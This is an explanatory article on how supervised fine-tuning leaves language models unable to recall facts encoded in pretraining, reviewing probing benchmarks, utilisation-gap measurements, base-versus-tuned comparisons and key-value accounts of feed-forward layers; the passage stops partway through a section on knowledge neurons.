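# Under-Use of Pretrained Knowledge in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Language Models

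## What a language model learns in pretraining and in fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the network trains on a very large body of text and becomes a base model, which can continue almost any passage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model to imitate given answers to given prompts, so that it responds to questions and instructions. Pretraining uses far more data than fine-tuning. Pretraining corpora contain 250 billion to 15 trillion tokens, according to *Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024), while fine-tuning may need only tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025). Most of a model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it can supply from its weights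 without documents or tools, therefore comes from pretraining.

Under-use of pretrained knowledge is the failure of a fine-tuned model to apply a fact or skill that its weights already contain. For example, a model may correctly complete a sentence from an encyclopedia but get the same fact wrong when a user asks about it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary accuracy scores do not distinguish this error from ignorance, although the two need different fixes. A missing fact calls for more data or a larger model in pretraining, whereas a fact that the model has but does not produce calls for changes after pretraining.

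### From text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and it starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that list has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 of them in that model) in an architecture called the transformer. Each token position keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer $\ell$, leaving out a rescaling operation, as

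$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Because each layer only adds to the vector, the final vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and what each layer added. Researchers can therefore ask which component contributed a particular part of an answer.

Attention, the first term added, moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, since a mask hides later tokens. It then converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. If a sentence opens with a band's name and stops just before the venue of its first concert, attention can carry information about the band to the last position,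 where the model must predict the venue.

The feed-forward layer, or MLP, processes each position separately. Its classic form computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $W_1$ expands the vector $h$ into a much wider one, $\sigma$ sets negative entries to zero, and $W_2$ projects the result back to the original width. Many current models use gated variants. Barez and colleagues associate attention mainly with routing information and feed-forward layers with transforming features and retrieving facts. A later section examines the view that feed-forward layers act as key-value memories, whose keys and values are different from those in attention. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

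### Two stages, almost one loss

Pretraining adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the negative log-likelihood of real text,

$$L_{\text{pre}} = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

In pretraining, the loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. The model learns facts as a by-product, since encoding where a band first played lets it put more probability on the right word when an article names the place. The loss contains no term for answering questions about the fact in another form.

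SFT keeps the formula and changes which tokens count. With a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$,

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

In an example from Xiao and Zhu, the prompt asks the model to square the number 2 and the target is "The result is 4". The model processes the whole sequence, but only the target's tokens contribute to the loss. The SFT loss measures agreement with one written answer, token by token, and is computed the same way whether or not the base model already encoded the fact in that answer.

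*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how much post-training can change a model's output. Given the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and the numbering of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models had learned the fact. Tülu 3 had also gone through reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of SFT, but it shows why a base model's raw continuation is a poor measure of its knowledge.

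Fine-tuning can aim at a single task or at general usefulness, and Sun and Dredze studied both. For single-task tuning, they trained separate copies of a model on summarisation, question writing, logical inference or paraphrase detection, with 6,000 examples for each dataset. For instruction tuning, they used TÜLU, a mixture of many kinds of requests and their answers. A single-task model can do well by learning one narrow format, while an instruction-tuned model has to infer the task from the wording of the prompt. Results from one setting may not carry over to the other, and much of the early work on stored facts used single-task tuning.

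Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which comes up repeatedly in this literature, is a way of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W$, adds to it the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and trains only those two. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, it trains about 66,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

In reinforcement learning with a correctness reward, the model trains on its own sampled attempts at a problem rather than on written answers. A checker marks each final answer right or wrong, and the update raises the probability of the attempts marked right.

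### Reading facts out of a model

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) popularized the idea of treating a language model as a store of facts. They tested pretrained models without fine-tuning, using facts written as sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". A model counted as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing word. The strongest model they tested was BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter transformer that fills gaps using the text on both sides. On some 34,000 facts from the database Wikidata, it ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time, compared with 22.0% for always guessing the most common answer for each relation. On one-to-one relations, such as capital cities, it reached 74.5%. The right word was among its top ten candidates in about 60% of cases overall, so the model's probabilities contained considerable knowledge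 that its first choice did not show.

In one of their examples, BERT-large was asked to complete "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in" and gave Rome and Florence about 17% each, then Naples, Milan and Bologna somewhat less. Florence is correct. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, outputs Rome, the first on the list. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so it would output Florence about one time in six. A temperature setting sharpens the distribution towards the greedy choice or flattens it. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, which for independent samples with success rate $p$ equals $1-(1-p)^k$. For Florence and ten samples, it is about 84%. But all five candidates are Italian cities, and a model that had only learned that the name sounds Italian might produce much the same list. A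 high pass@k can therefore reflect either a fact that greedy decoding misses or a short list of good guesses.

Petroni and colleagues regarded their scores as a lower bound on what the models knew, because they had written only one template per relation and another wording might have worked better. A later survey, in *How to Query Language Models?* (2021), supports this view, reporting that more varied prompts raised BERT's scores significantly. However, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) collects evidence that BERT could guess some answers from surface cues in the prompt, and that its accuracy fell steeply when researchers inserted a negation or an irrelevant statement. The scores are therefore only a loose lower bound, and they may overstate what the models knew when facts are easy to guess.

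Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, fine-tuned T5 models to answer questions with no accompanying document, a task they named closed-book question answering. Google had pretrained these models to restore deleted stretches of text. On the test set of TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the model with 220 million parameters scored 29.1% and the one with 11 billion scored 50.1%. Accuracy on held-out questions typically levelled off after a few hundred of the 20,000 training steps. This would be expected if fine-tuning mostly taught the model to answer in the required form from facts it already had, though the experiment did not test this directly.

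A change to pretraining helped more. Roberts and colleagues continued pretraining on Wikipedia sentences with a name or date deleted from each, then fine-tuned as before, and the 11-billion-parameter model reached 60.5%. In a comparison on a related model, deleting random spans from the same sentences brought no significant gain. Since the text was the same in both conditions, what the model had to predict mattered as well as its exposure to the facts.

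Their scores also had a measurement error that affects much later work. The automatic marking accepted only exact matches with a listed answer. When the team checked by hand 150 answers that had been marked wrong, only 62% were wrong. The rest were phrased differently from a listed answer, were correct but missing from the list, or responded to questions that nobody could answer without more context.

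### One question, three cases

Even perfect grading would not show why a model answered a question wrongly. Calderon and colleagues give the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis, but a model might name another British band.

The model may lack the fact because the pretraining text never mentioned it, or mentioned it too rarely for the weights to retain it. In that case, the model has produced a plausible name, and rewording the question will help only by luck.

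Alternatively, the model encodes the fact but fails to recall it when the question names the club and asks for the band. Given an article about Oasis that breaks off just before the venue's name, it supplies "the Boardwalk", and it may even answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played. Here, a fact counts as encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one favourable context, and as recalled if the model produces it in reply to an ordinary question. In the remaining case, the model recalls the fact and answers "Oasis".

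A model that gives the wrong band name may lack the fact or may only have failed to recall it, and an accuracy score records a zero either way. Distinguishing the two requires testing the same fact again in a context close to the one in which the model learned it. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found a similar separation when training BART, which had difficulty both remembering the details of a text and answering questions about the details it had remembered. A model may pass the favourable-context test by guessing from the surrounding text, which is why Calderon and colleagues selected facts whose completion was hard to guess. Failing the test also does not prove that the model lacks the fact, since it might still recall it in an untried context.

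A model has forgotten a fact if it encoded the fact before fine-tuning and no longer reproduces it in any favourable context afterwards. Under-use differs from forgetting because the fact is still in the model. A fall in a task score could result from either. For example, Sun and Dredze tuned models on classification tasks and found that the tuned models scored on average 61.4% lower on text-generation tasks than the same models without tuning. They describe this as a loss of ability, but a model tuned on thousands of examples with one-word labels may simply produce labels when the task calls for a summary. In that case, a better prompt might still get it to summarise.

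### Two claims about the cause

A fine-tuned model can encode facts that it fails to produce when answering questions. This gap can begin in pretraining, when the base model encodes facts it cannot recall, and persist through SFT. SFT can also create or widen the gap, so that the tuned model still encodes facts the base model could recall but no longer produces them. Both can happen in the same model, for different facts.

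Deciding between them requires the same facts, tested before and after tuning. For a fact that the model encodes at both points, the possible outcomes are these:

| Base model recalls the fact | Tuned model recalls the fact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | SFT left a gap from pretraining open |
| No | Yes | SFT closed the gap |
| Yes | No | SFT opened a gap |
| Yes | Yes | No gap at either point |

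A comparison of recall before and after fine-tuning has to track individual facts. If tuning makes a hundred facts recallable and a hundred others unrecallable, average accuracy stays the same, and an observer would wrongly conclude that tuning had no effect on recall. The facts must also be absent from the fine-tuning data, because otherwise the model could have learned a newly correct answer during fine-tuning.

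Prompt format is harder to control. Base models do badly on bare questions, so Sun and Dredze put four worked examples before each test item. Without these examples, a base model may seem unable to recall a fact when it has only failed to treat the text as a question, and SFT is then wrongly credited with improving recall. The opposite error is also possible, because their tuned models were highly sensitive to the wording of evaluation prompts. A tuned model may recall a fact in its training format but miss it in an unfamiliar one, which makes it look as though fine-tuning damaged the model's knowledge.

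Few studies meet all these conditions. Calderon and colleagues profiled 13 models of several families and sizes, but did not compare any model before and after tuning, so their results can show that recall fails but not which stage of training is responsible. Sun and Dredze did test the same checkpoints before and after tuning, but on tasks rather than individual facts. On some datasets, the base model's score stayed flat throughout pretraining, but further pretraining could still lead to improvements that appeared only after fine-tuning. For those skills, at least, SFT narrowed the gap between what the model had learned in pretraining and what it could do.

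## How much of what a model knows it fails to use

Measuring under-use takes two numbers for the same set of facts: the share $K$ that a model has, and the share $U$ that it uses when a task calls for them. The utilisation gap is the fraction of what the model has that it leaves unused,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{K-U}{K} = 1-\frac{U}{K}.$$

Two main studies have used models' outputs to measure how much knowledge the models fail to use. One fine-tuned models on a task built from facts they already knew, and the other asked finished models about each fact in several ways. Their estimates range from 18% to 94%, partly because the models differ greatly in size and the studies used different standards for knowing a fact and for using it.

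### A task built from known facts

In *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues set out to design a task that a model could not fail for lack of knowledge. They started from LAMA, Petroni and colleagues' collection of some 34,000 facts across 40 relations. For each model, they kept only the facts for which its top prediction was correct before any fine-tuning.

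To extract the facts, they used soft prompts, which are trainable vectors inserted before and after the name of the person or thing the fact is about. Each relation had its own vectors, which they trained on a separate set of facts while keeping the model's weights frozen.

They then turned every known fact into a retrieval problem. Given the question "Where did Barack Obama graduate from?", the model had to score the sentence "Barack Obama graduated from Harvard" above a set of wrong sentences. A random 60% of the known facts supplied the training examples and the other 40% the test. The model processed the question $q$ and a sentence $d$ together, and a newly added scoring head turned its final representation into a single number, $\mathrm{sim}(q,d)$. Training lowered the contrastive loss

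$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,d^+))}{\sum_{d}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,d))},$$

where $d^+$ is the right sentence and the sum covers all the candidates. In training there were 13 of them. Four of the wrong sentences changed the answer (Stanford for Harvard), four changed the person and four changed the relation, as in "Barack Obama was born in Harvard". When all 13 score the same, the loss is $\ln 13$, or 2.56, and it approaches zero as the right sentence's score rises above the rest. The test was harder. It included a sentence for every other possible answer and more than 300 further distractors, so random choice would almost never succeed.

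In all, the team carried out 1,134 fine-tuning runs on models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. For the smallest models they obtained these results:

| Model | Facts known ($K$) | Accuracy on held-out known facts ($A$) | Usable facts ($U = K \times A$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47% | 78% | 37% |
| RoBERTa | 37% | 79% | 29% |
| GPT-Neo | 35% | 81% | 29% |
| OPT-125M | 34% | 82% | 28% |

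OPT-125M, the smallest of a family of open models from Meta, could complete 34% of the facts and chose the right sentence for 82% of those in the test, so its usable share was 0.34 × 0.82, or 28%. Across all 34,000 facts, this means the model could complete about 11,600 and apply about 9,500, a difference of 2,100. Because $U/K$ is the task accuracy, the utilisation gap is 18% for OPT-125M and 22% for BERT.

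Kazemnejad and colleagues found that larger OPT models knew more facts but were no better at applying them. Only OPT-13B, about a hundred times the size of OPT-125M, could use as many facts as the small model knew. The team measured the gap as the share of all facts that a model knew but could not use, $K(1-A)$, and found it roughly constant across sizes. Because larger models knew more, however, the same gap was a smaller share of what they knew. OPT-125M knew 34% of the facts and could not use six points of that, or 18% of what it knew. If OPT-13B could use 34% and left another six points unused, it knew 40% and could not use 15% of what it knew. Scale may therefore have helped the models use facts a little, though far less than it helped them acquire facts.

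Accuracy fell much further for every model when the team repeated the experiment with 60% of the relations in training and the rest in the test, even though each model had completed all of the tested facts correctly beforehand. Training on one relation, such as a person's university, did not teach a model to pick out the right answer for another, such as birthplace. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fine-tuned models, because extraction had used a separate trained prompt for each relation, while the scorer had no help with new relations.

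### Whether the scoring task creates part of the gap

The base models were tested on completing statements, whereas the fine-tuned models had to judge finished sentences through a randomly initialized scoring head. Some of the fine-tuned models' errors may therefore come from the new task rather than from a failure to use the fact.

Kazemnejad and colleagues ran two checks that bear on whether the scoring head simply lacked training examples. Accuracy did not change when they varied the number of wrong sentences of each type from two to ten. It was also fairly stable when they built the task from smaller samples of the known facts, as long as they used more than 40% of them. If the head had simply lacked examples, more of them should have helped. The checks do not show whether any head of this kind could recover everything the model can complete.

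The difference in format may matter more. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) distinguish retrieving a person's attribute from classifying it, comparing it with someone else's, or searching for the person who has it. They found that models excel at retrieval but doubt that models can use stored facts flexibly in other tasks. Choosing among candidate sentences is closer to comparison than to completion. The type of wrong sentence a model chooses could help distinguish the two explanations. A model can reject a sentence about Bill Gates, or one about Obama's birthplace, by matching it against the words of the question, without knowing where Obama studied. Errors on those sentences would suggest a problem with the scorer, while choosing the sentence that names Stanford would suggest a problem with the fact itself.

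Some of the "known" facts may also have been good guesses. Always giving the most common answer for each relation scores 22% on LAMA, and soft prompts trained on many facts of one relation can pick up which answers are common. If a model only guessed a fact during extraction, it has no knowledge to apply later. In the table, models that "knew" more facts could use a smaller share of them, which fits this explanation, but four models of different designs are weak evidence. Fine-tuning may also have erased some facts, although the team chose a low learning rate to prevent this. Running the original soft prompts again on the tuned models would show how many remain. Guessing, forgetting and scoring errors would all make the gap look larger than it is, so the true gap for these models on this task is probably below 18–22%.

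### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI without using a new task. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who helped to form the Scottish band Love and Money. Two questions test whether the model encodes the fact. One gives the opening of the article up to the missing name, and the other gives the same opening followed by a question. Four more test recall without the article. Two of these ask for the bassist, each worded differently, and two are reversed, asking which band he formed with three former members of Friends Again. The last four repeat the recall questions as multiple choice.

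Each model answered every question eight times at a temperature of 1, and another language model graded the answers. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. It *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions, and *knows* the fact if it passes all four recall questions. The team tested recall with and without "thinking", meaning text that a model generates before its answer.

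These results sort the facts into five profiles. In an encoding failure, the model neither encodes nor knows the fact. In a recall failure, it encodes the fact but does not know it even with thinking. In direct recall, it encodes the fact and knows it without thinking. In recall with thinking, it encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking. The fifth profile, inference without encoding, covers the few facts that a model gets right only by thinking although it failed both encoding questions. The table gives each profile as a percentage of all facts for seven of the models. The last column is direct recall divided by the share encoded, which is equivalent to $U/K$.

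| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding | Encoded facts recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 | 0.3 | 69% |
| Gemma3-27b | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 | 47% |
| Gemma3-12b | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 | 0.9 | 37% |
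| Gemma3-4b | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 24% |
| Gemma3-1b | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 6% |

The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25–33% of all facts according to Calderon and colleagues' introduction, or 26–34% according to their results. Adding the two middle profiles gives 25.8% for Gemini-3-Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5. As a share of encoded facts, the utilisation gap is 26% and 35%, respectively. For these models and these facts, missing knowledge accounts for only a small part of the errors.

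In the Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the effect of size on recall depends on the denominator. Of the facts that each model encodes, the share it recalls directly rises from 6% in the smallest model to 47% in the largest. By this measure, recall improves considerably with size, though the largest model still misses more than half of what it encodes. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling increases what a model stores without necessarily improving its recall. As a share of all facts, those that a model encodes but does not recall directly do rise with size, from 13.5% to 40.2%, but the smallest model's share is low because it encodes so few facts.

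Recall failures were more common for rare facts. The team compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. In ten of the 13 models, popularity affected recall much more than encoding. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which often failed to encode rare facts.

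Reversed questions were also harder for every model except Gemini-2.5-Flash. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both reversed questions for 74%. In multiple choice the disadvantage disappeared, and nine models did better on the reversed form. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and fail only to produce the answer. But a model could answer the multiple-choice version with only the direct association, because once "Love and Money" appears among the options, it can check that option against what it knows about the band's bassist. A later section examines why reversed questions fail.

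### How much of the gap follows from the definitions

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two questions, but as knowing it only if it passes all four others. This difference would create a gap even if all six questions were equally hard. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the rest, it would encode 99% of the facts ($1-0.1^2 = 0.99$) but know only 66% ($0.9^4 = 0.66$). About a third of its encoded facts would then count as "unrecalled". Real results are not independent, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the next, but the effect is still large enough to make the standard for "known" worth examining.

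Under the full definition, GPT-5 fails to recall 35% of the facts it encodes. Counting only the two direct questions lowers this to 17%, so the requirement to answer in both directions accounts for about half of the gap. Counting only the reversed questions gives 26%, so about 8% of encoded facts fail in both directions (17 + 26 − 35). For some of these, GPT-5 might still answer one of the two phrasings in a direction correctly. If one correct answer were enough for recall, as it is for encoding, the gap would be at most about 8%.

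Both standards are valid. The strict definition is the relevant one for a user who asks about the Boardwalk club and wants the name of the band, because it doesn't help them that the model can name the club when asked about the band. But it would be too strong to say that GPT-5 cannot recall a third of the facts it encodes, since it can recall most of those facts when asked from one direction or the other.

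Phrasing seems to matter less than direction. Calderon and colleagues compared success rates on the formal and natural wordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. These tests compare overall rates, so they could miss a model that fails on one set of facts in the formal wording and a different set in the natural one. Both sets count as failures under the definition of "known". The pass mark of one half matters little, since the team found the same broad pattern with other pass marks, including 99%.

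All these percentages also depend on which facts the researchers chose to ask about. WikiProfile draws on the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers are likely to include in pretraining, so its encoding rates probably exceed those for more obscure material. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, object that fixed questions can measure only the knowledge a benchmark's designers thought to test. They instead ask a model for everything it knows about each of 10,000 subjects, check its statements against Wikipedia and web pages, and measure how much of the reference material it covers. This removes the bias in the choice of questions but makes under-use harder to identify, because a model may omit a fact it would have supplied if asked.

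### Base and tuned versions of the same model

WikiProfile covers only finished models, so it cannot by itself show that SFT causes recall failures. Three recent studies compare base and tuned versions of the same model, but none tests encoding separately from recall.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, recording each question's result before and after training. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate losses overall, largest on questions about culture and general knowledge, and substantial gains in mathematics. They note that a loss may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has, and that many of the gains probably reflect better elicitation. Multiple choice may also hide recall failures, since models tested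 on WikiProfile could often recognise answers they did not produce.

The smaller losses may partly reflect guessing. With four options and an accuracy of 80%, about 6.7% of answers are lucky guesses. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues multiply that share by the overall error rate after training and subtract the result from the measured loss. But this correction is too small, because a model that had to guess the first time will usually have to guess again, and will then be wrong three times in four. If a model's knowledge did not change and its accuracy stayed at 80%, 5% of the questions would still go from right to wrong. The correction would remove only 1.3 percentage points, leaving 3.7 points of apparent forgetting.

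Post-training can also change how a model weighs its memory against its prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that stated a falsehood, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. Post-training made Qwen3 models 12.7 percentage points less likely to give the memorised answer. In the Ministral-3 family, it made the Instruct versions 20.9 points more likely to give that answer and the Reasoning versions 5 points less likely. Rewording the question changed one Qwen3 model's rate by 95 points. These shifts show that post-training can have opposite effects in different model families, and even in two tuned versions of one base model. They do not measure lost recall, because a model that answers "London" may know that the capital is Warsaw and be following the prompt.

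Khalil and Mourad (2026) give the clearest case of a tuned model recalling less than its base model in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*. They asked for the areas of 100 places, such as lakes, sampled 8 to 12 answers to each question, and accepted answers within 5% of the true area. The most frequent answer from the base version of Gemma-3-27b was right for 88 places. For the instruction-tuned version, it was right for 59 through the chat interface and 58 with the base model's sentence-completion prompts. An unfamiliar prompt format probably doesn't explain the drop, since the tuned model did no better in its own format. The share of places with at least one right answer among the samples also fell, from 95% to 69%.

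The loss varied greatly between models. Gemma-3-12b fell from 72% to 37% in its chat interface, while Gemma-2-27b and Mistral-Nemo each lost only eight points, which could be chance in a test of 100 items. Khalil and Mourad also ran their full question-answering system, which covers six relations, on both versions of each model. The tuned version scored 0.085 lower for both Gemma 3 models, 0.016 lower for Mistral-Nemo and no lower for Gemma-2-27b. Post-training therefore impairs recall in some models, but it does not have to. SFT is usually only one stage of post-training, so its share of the loss is unknown.

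Correct answers disappeared from the tuned Gemma model's samples, and Khalil and Mourad infer that the model forgot facts. A dozen samples cannot establish this, because tuning may have made the model's answers more uniform, so that a correct answer with a low probability would rarely appear. A fact can also be absent from every sample yet return in a more favourable context. WikiProfile already includes the post-trained Gemma3-27b, which encoded 76.4% of the facts and directly recalled 36.2%. Testing its base version on the same questions would show how much of the gap between encoding and recall came from post-training, and how many facts post-training made the model forget.

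## How feed-forward layers store facts

If a model encodes a fact but fails to recall it, its weights must hold the fact in a form that only some inputs can retrieve. Research on where models store facts has focused on feed-forward layers, which contain about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer layer. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each of these layers works as a collection of memory cells. Each cell compares the input with a pattern and adds a fixed vector to the output, scaled by how closely the input and pattern match.

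### The key-value formula

Dropping the bias terms and writing vectors as rows turns the feed-forward formula given earlier into

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)V.$$

$K$ and $V$ each have $d_m$ rows, one for every cell, and each row is as long as the input $x$. ($K$ is the same matrix as $W_1$ in the earlier formula, and the rows of $V$ are the columns of $W_2$.) Multiplying $x$ by $K^\top$ takes the dot product of the input with every row of $K$. The function $f$ then sets negative results to zero, and multiplying by $V$ adds up the rows of $V$, each weighted by its cell's result:

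$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x\cdot k_i).$$

Here $k_i$ is the key of cell $i$, $v_i$ is its value and $m_i$ is its memory coefficient. A dot product is large when two vectors point in a similar direction, so the coefficient measures how well the input matches the key. The value doesn't depend on the input. Many papers call a cell a neuron.

Suppose a layer has two cells with the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first cell's value raises the score of "Paris" and the second's raises the score of "Rome". A question about the capital of France reaches the layer as the input (0.9, 0.2). The coefficients are then 0.9 and 0.2, so the layer adds much more of the Paris value than of the Rome value, and the model answers "Paris". If another wording of the question reaches the layer as (0.2, 0.9), the coefficients swap and the model answers "Rome". The layer still contains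 the Paris cell, with the same weights, but the second input activates the Rome cell more strongly. An input of (−0.5, −0.3) would match neither key, and the layer would add nothing.

Geva and colleagues compared this formula with a neural memory, an earlier network design that also has keys and values but uses softmax in place of $f$. Softmax makes the coefficients positive and makes them sum to one. It turns (0.9, 0.2) into (0.67, 0.33) and (−0.5, −0.3) into (0.45, 0.55), so a softmax memory returns a mixture of its values even when the input matches none of its keys. Raising one coefficient also lowers the others, whereas each coefficient in a feed-forward layer is independent of the other cells.

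In SwiGLU, a common gated variant, each cell has a second matching vector $g_i$:

$$m_i = (x\cdot g_i)\,\mathrm{Swish}(x\cdot k_i), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The output is still a weighted sum of values, so the key-value reading applies, but the layer doesn't always add a value when the input matches its key. If $x\cdot k_i$ is 2, the Swish term is 1.76, and multiplying it by $x\cdot g_i$ gives the coefficient. The coefficient is 2.64 when $x\cdot g_i$ is 1.5 and zero when $x\cdot g_i$ is 0. When $x\cdot g_i$ is −1, the coefficient is −1.76 and the layer subtracts the value.

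### What the keys match and what the values add

The formula describes any feed-forward layer, including an untrained one, so it does not show that the cells contain anything meaningful. To test whether they do, Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They sampled ten keys from the 4,096 cells in each layer. For each key, they computed the coefficient on every prefix of every training sentence and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest values. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They labelled a pattern shallow if it concerned wording, such as a shared last word, and semantic if it concerned topic or meaning.

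The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones became more common from layer 10. One key in the first layer matched text ending in "substitutes", while one in the last layer matched passages about television programmes. Only one student labelled each key, but an automatic test on 1,600 keys supported the same trend. Deleting the last word of a matching text reduced the coefficient less in the upper layers, which is consistent with keys there depending less on exact wording.

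The paper interprets each value by multiplying it by the model's output matrix, which normally converts the final vector into word scores. This ranks the whole vocabulary for each cell. The paper then checks whether the top-ranked word is also the next word in the text that best matched the cell's key. Agreement was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and rose to as much as 3.5% in the upper layers. Chance would give 0.0004%, so keys and values in the upper layers are clearly related, although more than 96% of cells there still fail the test. The test is strict because it uses only one word and one text per cell. Lower layers may also fail it because their vectors are not yet in the format that the output matrix is meant to convert.

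The clearest matches were common phrases. One value in layer 15 had "part" as its top word, and "part" came next in 92% of the 50 texts that best matched its key, including one ending in "owing in large". Cells like this store useful knowledge about English, which is quite different from a fact such as where a band played its first gig.

In a follow-up study, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) examined the 30 highest-ranked words for each sampled value, rather than only the top one. They asked annotators to find concepts shared by at least four of the words. In the Wikipedia model, 55% of the words belonged to such a concept, compared with 23% for random vectors. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the figures were 37% and 16%. The highest-ranked words for one GPT-2 value included "drinks",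 "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Annotators found concepts in every layer, including those where the single-word test had found almost nothing.

Adding $m_i v_i$ to the residual stream multiplies the probability of a word $w$, before rescaling, by

$$\exp(m_i\, e_w\cdot v_i),$$

where $e_w$ is the word's vector in the output matrix. The product $e_w\cdot v_i$ is fixed by the weights, while $m_i$ depends on the input. If the fixed part is 0.5, a coefficient of 2 multiplies the probability by 2.7 and a coefficient of 4 multiplies it by 7.4. The same stored value can therefore have a slight or a decisive effect on the answer.

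The team tested this by setting the coefficients of ten values in GPT-2 to 3, choosing values that make words such as "safe" and "thank" more likely. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model became somewhat worse at predicting text. The stored values did not change, so the change in behaviour came entirely from how strongly the model used them.

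They also found that words usually reach first place because some values promote them strongly, while words that lose first place are barely promoted or suppressed directly. In a larger GPT-2 model, the ten most influential cells in a layer gave an average score of 1.3 to a word as it moved into first place and stayed there, and 0.1 to a word as it dropped out of first place. A correct answer can therefore lose just because the layer promotes another word more.

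### Cells linked to individual facts

Both of these studies examined what given cells contained, whereas Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, started from 27,738 facts and searched for the cells that express each one. They used BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 3,072 cells, and wrote every fact as several fill-in-the-blank sentences.

For each sentence, they estimated how much every cell contributes to the probability $P$ of the right answer. The method raises a cell's coefficient from zero to its actual value $\bar m_i$ and adds up the effect on $P$ along the way:

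$$\mathrm{Attr}(m_i) = \bar m_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar m_i)}{\partial m_i}\,d\alpha.$$

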